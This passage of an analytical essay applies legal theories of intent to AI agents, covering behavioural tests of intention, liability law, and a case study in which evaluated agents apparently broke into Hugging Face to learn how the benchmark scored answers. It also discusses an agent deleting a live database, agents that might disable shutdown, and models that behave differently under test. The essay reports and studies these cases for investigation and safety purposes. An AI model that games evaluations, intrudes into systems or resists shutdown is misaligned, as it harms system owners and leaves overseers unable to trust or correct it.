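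The requirement of commitment is awkward to apply to an agent with a fixed policy, which is arguably committed to everything it would do in any situation it might meet. Ashton suggests that if the policy includes a crime in some circumstance, a strict reading of the law on attempts would already make it a crime to release the agent.

### Does this count too much as intended?

A surgeon who operates to save a patient's life is practically certain that the patient will be in pain afterwards. The operation causes the pain, so the surgeon obliquely intends it by Ashton's definition. Ashton says the same of a patient who has a tooth pulled and foresees the pain. He does not consider the surgeon culpable, but he thinks the excuse has to come from outside the theory of intent, for example from the doctrine of double effect or the defence of necessity.

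Counting a foreseen harm as intended works in court, where a judge can consider an excuse after a finding of intent, but it works less well as a constraint on a machine. If a hospital's planning system could never choose an action that it foresaw would cause pain, it could schedule hardly any operations. Its designers would also have to build in the excuses that permit such harm.

The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for results that a person is trying to avoid. In his example, a father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grave injuries but that the child would otherwise die. Whether the exception applies depends on how the result is described. If the result is serious harm to the child, the exception applies, because the father was trying to prevent serious harm. If it is a broken leg, the exception doesn't clearly apply, because he wasn't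 trying to prevent one. The surgeon's case has the same problem, since she was trying to prevent death but not pain.

Ashton's definition of direct intent counts even more results as intended. It treats a foreseeable result as the agent's aim if an alternative would have been less likely to cause it. He argues that if someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head, a court would infer the aim from the act. But the rule doesn't require the result to be likely. The surgeon could have refused to operate, so she would directly intend the pain. A driver who could have stayed at home would directly intend any accident he foresaw as possible. Ashton acknowledges part of this problem when he remarks that a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage. The rule is a reasonable guide for inferring intent from evidence, but as a definition it removes the distinction between purpose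 and recklessness.

Repeated actions cause a further problem. Suppose an agent deletes 500 old databases a year, and each deletion has an independent 1% chance of destroying someone's only copy. No particular loss is likely, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the year's deletions count as one action, the agent obliquely intends that somebody will lose data. By the same reasoning, a railway that expects a fatal accident every few years obliquely intends a death. Recklessness is a better category for such cases, because it depends on whether the risk was justified.

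For some wrongs, foresight should not be enough to establish intent. *'Hard AI Crime'* gives the example of taking someone's bicycle, which is theft only if the taker intends to deprive the owner of it permanently. In financial markets, spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so as to mislead other traders. A legitimate trading algorithm may predict with near certainty that it will cancel most of its orders as prices change. If oblique intent to cancel were enough, ordinary trading could be treated as spoofing.

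### Foresight in an agent that does not plan

Oblique intent depends on the agent's own probabilities, but some agents don't predict the results of their actions. A model-free reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action leads to, and adjusts the estimates after each attempt. It has no model of why one action yields more reward than another.

Suppose such a learner goes through the database story thousands of times. Its estimates approach 9 for deleting and 0 for waiting, so it deletes. Neither number represents the disk, the job or the customer. If the designers added a penalty of 4 for losing the records, the estimate for deleting would approach 5 (10 − 4 − 1), but nobody could tell from that number that the learner expected a loss.

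One can still argue that the learner has a kind of intention. Ashton notes that model-free learners plan implicitly, because the rewards of later states feed back into their estimates. We can also apply the counterfactual test to training. If the disk had always had enough space, waiting would have yielded 10 and deleting 9, so the learner would have learned to wait. So it deletes because deletion frees space, as a planning agent does.

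However, the reason seems to belong to the training rather than to the agent at the time it acts. If an engineer plugs in a second disk, a planner that knows about the disk will wait, but the learner will keep deleting until enough new attempts have changed its estimates. Ashton also doubts that a learner intends the results of exploratory actions, since it takes those actions to find out what their results are.

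Even if we accept the argument that the learner has an aim, it doesn't show that the learner has foresight. In the original story, training the learner in a world where the records always survived would leave both estimates unchanged. Such an agent could therefore have something like a purpose without anything like knowledge, so oblique intent would not apply to it, however certain the harm was.

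One response is to ask what a reasonable agent would have foreseen. English law tried this with people in *DPP v Smith* (1961), which treated the natural consequences of an act as intended. The law soon abandoned this approach because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Wilful blindness may be a better model. Under this rule, courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The rule could apply to a company that chose an agent incapable of predicting harm so that the company could later deny knowing of any.

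Language models can often describe the consequences of a deletion when asked, but that doesn't show that the prediction played any part in the decision. Ashton expected foresight to be easier to establish in algorithms than in people, because we can look inside an algorithm. That is plausible for a planner with an explicit list of probabilities, but a large neural network has no such list.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can manage without settling what goes on inside an AI system. They describe legal intent as a tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and say that courts routinely infer or impute it and sometimes treat it as a fiction. Courts could handle AI systems in the same way. But imputing foresight to a system in order to compensate a victim does not show that the system foresaw anything, so an engineer trying to prevent another deletion should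 not treat the judgment as evidence that it did.

### How people judge foreseen harms

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. Some participants read that the programme would also harm the environment, and others that it would help the environment. In both stories the chairman knows about this effect and says he doesn't care about it. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he helped it intentionally.

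The chairman has the same aim and certainty in both stories. He intended neither effect under the counterfactual test, but obliquely intended both under Ashton's extension. Neither definition reproduces the difference, which seems to depend on whether the effect was bad.

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' trolley experiment, by contrast, participants always thought it more likely that Hank threw the switch to save people than to kill. The results are compatible, because someone can do a thing intentionally without doing it for its own sake. But they show that the wording of the question matters. A jury asked whether an AI system "intentionally" destroyed data might answer differently from one asked whether it acted "in order to" destroy it.

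Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI system decided for itself in their stories about hacked bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions. The table gives the average ratings out of 100, with the ratings for the system listed first.

| Version | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 62.2 / 82 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81 |
| The user asks for money and the system chooses hacking | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
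| The system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 / 48 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

Participants gave a lower foreseeability rating to a system that was ordered to hack bank accounts than to one that thought of the idea itself. This is surprising, because the system following orders has at least as much reason to expect losses. Participants seem to have rated whoever chose the hacking as better able to foresee its results. If jurors think the same way, the legal distinction between what a system chose and what it knew may be hard to maintain in practice.

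Once the system could choose the means, also giving it a goal of its own made little difference. When 50 participants in an earlier study explained their ratings, 26% of responses mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned the breaking of norms.

Another study recruited 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the system, even when the two did the same thing. Adding a developer to the story lowered the human user's causal ratings but not the system's. None of the studies asked participants to apply a legal standard.

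### What the law asks of people

Since AI systems can't be defendants, courts usually look at what people did and knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Ashton discusses, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because one side had known of the other's mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when he set the extreme price nine months earlier. Nobody showed that he knew other traders would accept it only by mistake, so the argument failed. The court relied on the programs being deterministic, so the ruling doesn't settle whose knowledge would matter for a system that learns its behaviour.

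California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that added the section, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It cited an attempt in Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

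The section doesn't make a claim easier to prove. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a plaintiff alleging negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of the injury. In the case of the deleted database, the company might have breached its duty by letting the agent delete data without confirmation. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agent foresaw or intended the loss, although doing so could help show what the company should have expected.

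The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, asks even less about anyone's state of mind. It treats software as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without requiring proof of intent or negligence. It covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier:

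- A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely.

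The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. DataGuidance, a legal information service, says that under recital 48 of the Directive, claimants can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining an AI system's specific characteristics.

The Directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not use it to recover the cost of its lost database, though other national rules might help. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could bring a claim. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumed causal link by arguing that a faulty script would have deleted the photographs ten minutes later. The Directive's definitions do not include "causal link", so a national court would have to decide whether the but-for test applies.

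## Can an AI system's intentions be tested from its behaviour?

The counterfactual test of intention requires knowing an agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can look up for a trained AI system. But an investigator can often change the system's situation and watch how it responds. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's database when it has one disk but not when an engineer plugs in a second, that is evidence that it deletes the database to free space.

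### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching the response

Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a behavioural definition of intention. They represent the agent by a rule Γ, called a policy oracle, which gives the policy the agent follows in each version of its environment. Let M be the actual environment and π = Γ(M) the agent's policy there. The behavioural definition keeps the conditions of their subjective definition, including the minimal set of variables Y and the chosen contexts, but replaces the comparison of expected utilities with

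Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M; Y as under π in the chosen contexts).

The investigator guarantees the outcomes and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The investigator doesn't need to know the agent's utilities, and the diagram describes the world instead of the agent's beliefs.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions:

- Under every intervention, the agent follows a policy that maximises its expected utility. They call such an agent robustly optimal.
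- The agent follows π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π yields strictly more utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes π would produce anyway leaves the utility of π unchanged. If the agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must do at least as well as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if π̂ does better than π once the outcomes are guaranteed, an optimal agent will switch. If the two do equally well, the second assumption is needed to ensure that it switches. For example, if deleting the database took no effort, deleting and waiting would both yield 10 once the space was guaranteed. An agent that kept deleting out of habit would then seem not to have intended to free space.

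The first assumption is strong, because an agent that always does what is best in the actual world has no false beliefs that affect its choices. So the theorem doesn't cover the PocketOS agent if it really mistook live data for a test copy. It also doesn't cover a model-free learner that keeps deleting after someone adds a disk, unless the investigator retrains the learner in each version of the environment.

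### A game agent and GPT-4

In their 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues first applied the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on these levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. Watching the two agents play the standard levels would not have revealed this difference.

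Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 by changing the prompt instead. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user also wrote that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

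In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at the banana. In a third version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

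These demonstrations used a model that is now several generations old. The paper prints only one reply to each prompt, so some of the differences could be due to random variation. A proper test would compare how often a model gives each kind of reply over many runs.

### When the guarantee changes something else

One of the demonstrations went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4 behaved differently once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive use of the definition implies that it translated the text in order to give him that knowledge.

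Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have changed what GPT-4 believed. Perhaps it hadn't recognised what the text was for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to convey the knowledge. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the sentence changed the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. They say that conveying the knowledge may then have been intentional. But even this doesn't follow, because a user who already knows how to make an explosive can still want a translation. A model that only wanted to provide the translation could have treated conveying the knowledge as a side effect.

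A useful control prompt would name the explosive but have the user say that he does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming the explosive was enough to cause the refusal, and the original result would be no evidence that GPT-4 intended to inform him. The apple was this kind of control in the banana test.

It is harder to find out whether the sentence changed the model's beliefs or its goals. An investigator could ask the model in a fresh conversation what the French text describes. If it can't answer, it probably lacked that knowledge when it translated the text. A correct answer is less informative, because a model may recognise something when asked without having used that knowledge earlier.

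### Separating a motive from a mistake

The same problem arises with the deleted database, since an agent might delete it because it doesn't care about the loss, because it wants the loss, or because it is mistaken about what it is deleting. Consider three agents:

- The indifferent agent has the original utility, U = 10J − A.
- The hostile agent gains 5 from the loss, so U = 10J + 5L − A.
- The mistaken agent would lose 12 from the loss, so U = 10J − 12L − A, but it believes that the database is a test copy.

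The table shows what each agent does if it chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

| Situation | Indifferent | Hostile | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original night | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| A second disk provides the space | Waits | Deletes | Waits |
| The customer will lose her records anyway | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Both of these | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| The agent learns that the database is live | Deletes | Deletes | Waits |

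The second disk identifies the hostile agent, and correcting the agent's beliefs identifies the mistaken one. Guaranteeing only the loss does not reveal whether an agent intended it. The hostile agent changes its policy only if both the space and the loss are guaranteed, so an agent that passes a test of one outcome at a time may still have intended the harm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

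Correcting an agent's beliefs can also change its goals, as may have happened with the explosive. A message saying that the database is live might remind the agent of a rule against deleting live data. An investigator could check for this by telling the agent instead that a different database is live. If the agent still leaves the customer's database alone, the original message probably did more than correct a mistaken belief.

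Similar comparisons could show why an agent disables a program that is about to shut it down. The agent may need to stay on to finish its tasks, like the coffee robot described by Ward and colleagues. If so, it should accept the shutdown when another system is certain to finish them. If it misunderstood its instructions and thought its tasks took priority over the shutdown, it should accept the shutdown when told clearly that they don't. An agent that resists in both situations is more likely to value its own operation. But obeying the clearer instruction wouldn't prove that the agent had been confused, because a direct order might outweigh a wish to stay on.

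All these comparisons require a way to decide when a model has done something different. Ward and colleagues compare the meaning of its replies, not the exact words. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* why comparing meaning matters for predicting what an agent would have done in another situation. For example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. A method that works with tokens, the units of text a model produces, would make option 2 more likely in the new scene. Their method classifies hiding as cautious rather than courageous, and so predicts another cautious choice. On text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original behaviour better than a token-level method did.

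However, someone has to choose the categories. Suppose the agent responds to a warning by moving the database to another disk. Its action has changed if the category is "destroys the customer's records", but not if it is "removes the database from this disk". The closeness problem therefore also arises when describing the behaviour.

### How close an agent comes to making an outcome certain

Another method compares the agent with the best and worst it could have done. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, introduced it for Markov decision processes, and the 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* develops it further. For a given state and outcome, let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the outcome under any policy, and let P_agent be the probability under the agent's own policy.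 Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient near 1 means that the agent makes the outcome almost as likely as it can. The thesis treats this as evidence of intention, and treats agency as a measure of how much confidence to place in that evidence. The quotient need not be exactly 1, because an agent that aims at an outcome may fall short through incomplete training, competing goals or an inaccurate model of its environment.

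For a whole sequence of states, the method averages the quotients, weighting each by the agency in that state. Suppose a car is heading for a pedestrian, and that at three successive moments its agency over the collision is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. If its quotients are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.85.

Braking at the last moment hardly lowers the figure, because by then the car can do little to prevent the collision.

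If the average is neither clearly high nor clearly low, or if there was too little agency, the investigator generates similar scenarios and repeats the calculation. The deleted database shows why this can be necessary. In a model without the faulty script, deleting makes the loss certain and waiting prevents it. The quotient for the loss is therefore 1 on the original night whether the agent is indifferent or hostile, so the method can't distinguish an aim from a side effect using that night alone.

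Now suppose the investigator adds a night on which the disk has plenty of space.

| Quotient for | Agent | Full disk | Plenty of space | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | Indifferent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The loss | Hostile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The finished job | Either | 1 | No agency | 1 |

The job finishes anyway when there is plenty of space, so that night has no weight in the last row. The averages now differ between the two agents. But the 0.5 depends on the mix of scenarios, and would be 0.9 if the disk were full on nine nights out of ten. The individual results are more informative than the average because they show that the indifferent agent deletes only when it needs the space.

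The method also has trouble with pre-emption. If the model includes the faulty script, the records are gone by morning whatever the agent does. Agency over the loss is then 0, so the quotient is undefined, even if the agent wants the records gone.

### What an agent responds to

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, infer an agent's purposes without assuming that it maximises utility. They link two copies of a causal model. One copy describes what would happen without the agent. In the other, the agent sets a variable X according to a rule

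X\* = f(Y),

where Y is the value that some outcome would have had if the agent had not intervened. For example, someone turns on a heater if the room would otherwise be cold.

They use this model to detect whether an agent is present. In a simulation, a heater and the weather both affect a room's temperature but are independent. Once an agent starts turning on the heater whenever the room would otherwise be cold, 10,000 data points show a clear dependence between the heater and the weather. An observer who is sure that neither affects the other can conclude that something is controlling the heater. But a thermostat would produce the same dependence, so the test detects control, which is not necessarily what most people would call intention. An agent can also escape detection by setting the heater exactly as it would have been set anyway.

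Compagno and Zennaro find out what the agent is aiming at by intervening on the effects of its action one at a time. In their second simulation, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and the agent smokes for pleasure. The simulation's equations imply that it smokes about 60% of the time. It still smokes at that rate when the damage is removed, but it never smokes when the pleasure is removed.

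This test resembles the one that Ward and colleagues propose, and it has a similar difficulty with agents that have several reasons for acting, since the basic version allows for only one. The direction of an agent's response also matters. A person who smokes less because of the damage is responding to the damage, but is trying to avoid it. Similarly, an agent that leaves the database alone because it would be penalised for the loss is trying to avoid the loss.

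Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure, so their method can't tell whether its behaviour reflects a motive or a mistaken belief about that structure. They say that future work would have to relax this assumption for more complex systems, where an agent may misunderstand its situation.

### What behaviour leaves open

An investigator who can't run new tests has to predict what an agent would do from what it has already done. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far this is possible. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. Even then, several internal models can fit the same behaviour and imply different choices in other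 environments.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to maximise good outcomes. The hospital considers using the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The table gives the share of good outcomes according to two internal models.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, both models | 40% | 60% |
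| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about every patient observed so far, but for patients on the drug, the AI would choose B under the first model and A under the second. The observations imply only that the AI expects B to do between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than A.

The paper's formula for this range implies that an observer who knows nothing else about the patient or the causal structure can use the observations to rule out a decision only if the new condition already held in more than half of the cases. In the example, 40% of the patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so no results could have ruled out either treatment.

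The same limit applies to models that recognise tests. Suppose a model's choices may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, and an investigator has watched it mostly in tests. The investigator has then seen few cases of real use and, without further assumptions, can't rule out any decision there. The model may still behave the same way in real use, but its test results don't prove that it will. Unusual prompts make the problem worse. A model told that "the customer will lose her records anyway" might suspect a test and change its behaviour for that reason. A control prompt with an equally odd but irrelevant sentence would help show whether this had happened.

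Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about the harm an agent expects to cause. They define harm as Richens and colleagues do, by comparison with a default action. Let p be the probability of a good outcome after the agent's action and p₀ the probability after the default. If an outcome is either good or bad, the definition implies that

max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p).

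The paper gives different bounds, with p in place of 1 − p, but these can't be right. If the action and the default both always succeeded, the paper's bounds would give a harm of 1, although nobody would be worse off.

For the two treatments discussed earlier, which both saved 80% of patients when half would have survived untreated, the corrected bounds put the expected harm between 0 and 0.2. The true values are 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other. An observer who knows only the survival rates therefore can't tell whether the agent believes its treatment harms nobody or a fifth of patients. For the database agent, the bounds give an exact value. The agent expects the customer to keep her records if it waits and to lose them if it deletes, so p₀ = 1, p = 0 and the expected harm is 1.

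Fairness is harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues call an agent fair if it expects the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness by this standard, so behaviour alone cannot show that an agent means to be unfair.

These results are about predicting untested situations. The paper also proves that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible internal models. This supports changing a scenario in several ways instead of studying one log more closely.

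### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a more direct view of their intentions. In the banana test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to include its reasoning. It wrote that it needed to make the user say "monkey" first, and its behaviour fitted this plan.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards, because it can influence the action. An investigator still has to check that it did, for example by rerunning the step many times with a neutral sentence in place of the stated reason. If the agent wrote that it needed space but deletes the database just as often without that sentence, the sentence made little difference. The need for space may still have been the reason, since a model can respond to something without writing it down. Adding the second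 disk would test that directly.

Omissions from an AI system's written reasoning are weak evidence of what it intended. An agent may have predicted a customer's loss without mentioning her. If developers trained a model to avoid suspicious statements in its reasoning, it might stop writing them without changing what it does.

An agent's attempt to hide an action suggests that it expected someone to object. This is stronger evidence of what the agent knew than of what it wanted, because an agent may hide a side effect as readily as an effect it intended.

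### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff worked on the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

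Accounts of the agents' motive differ. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored their answers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) says the agents were looking for ways to make the automated evaluation accept answers they had reached by cheating, and that the attack became part of that research.

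The accounts predict different behaviour. Agents that wanted only the solutions would have had no reason to attack if they already had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring might still have had a reason. Giving the agents the scoring rules instead should have had the opposite effect. But on both accounts, the agents sought a means of doing well in the evaluation, and the break-in was a step in their plan. By the counterfactual test, they therefore intended to break in, whichever account is right.

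The agents' written reasoning also raises the question of whether the intention belonged to individual agents or to the group. About 1,200 agents worked together, and Mother Jones reports that some gave up their own success for the group. One wrote "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, but was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail individually. An influence diagram that used only each agent's own score as its utility would not predict this. An investigator would have to include the group's success in each agent's utility, or treat the group as a single agent.

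This is richer evidence than the PocketOS agent's account, because the agents wrote much of it while they were working. But the investigators didn't have time to analyse it all themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the attack. They noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, who called the AI analysis of the agents "very credulous" and said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. This matters especially for motive, because accepting an agent's stated reason does not test whether it was the real one. One safeguard would be to have one analyst infer the motive from the actions alone and another from the reasoning, and compare their conclusions.

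The investigation was also narrow. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set its terms, allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, and limited them to studying the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months. If the agents formed an aim before that week, the evidence might therefore show it only as an established plan. METR's conclusion about the motive is plausible, but it is an interpretation of a partial record.

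METR had already asked for better access after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder, it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. One question it wants them to answer is whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer that from a log, but if they could run the same models in a safe copy of the evaluation, they could supply the solutions, explain the scoring or explicitly forbid the break-in, and measure how often the agents still try it.
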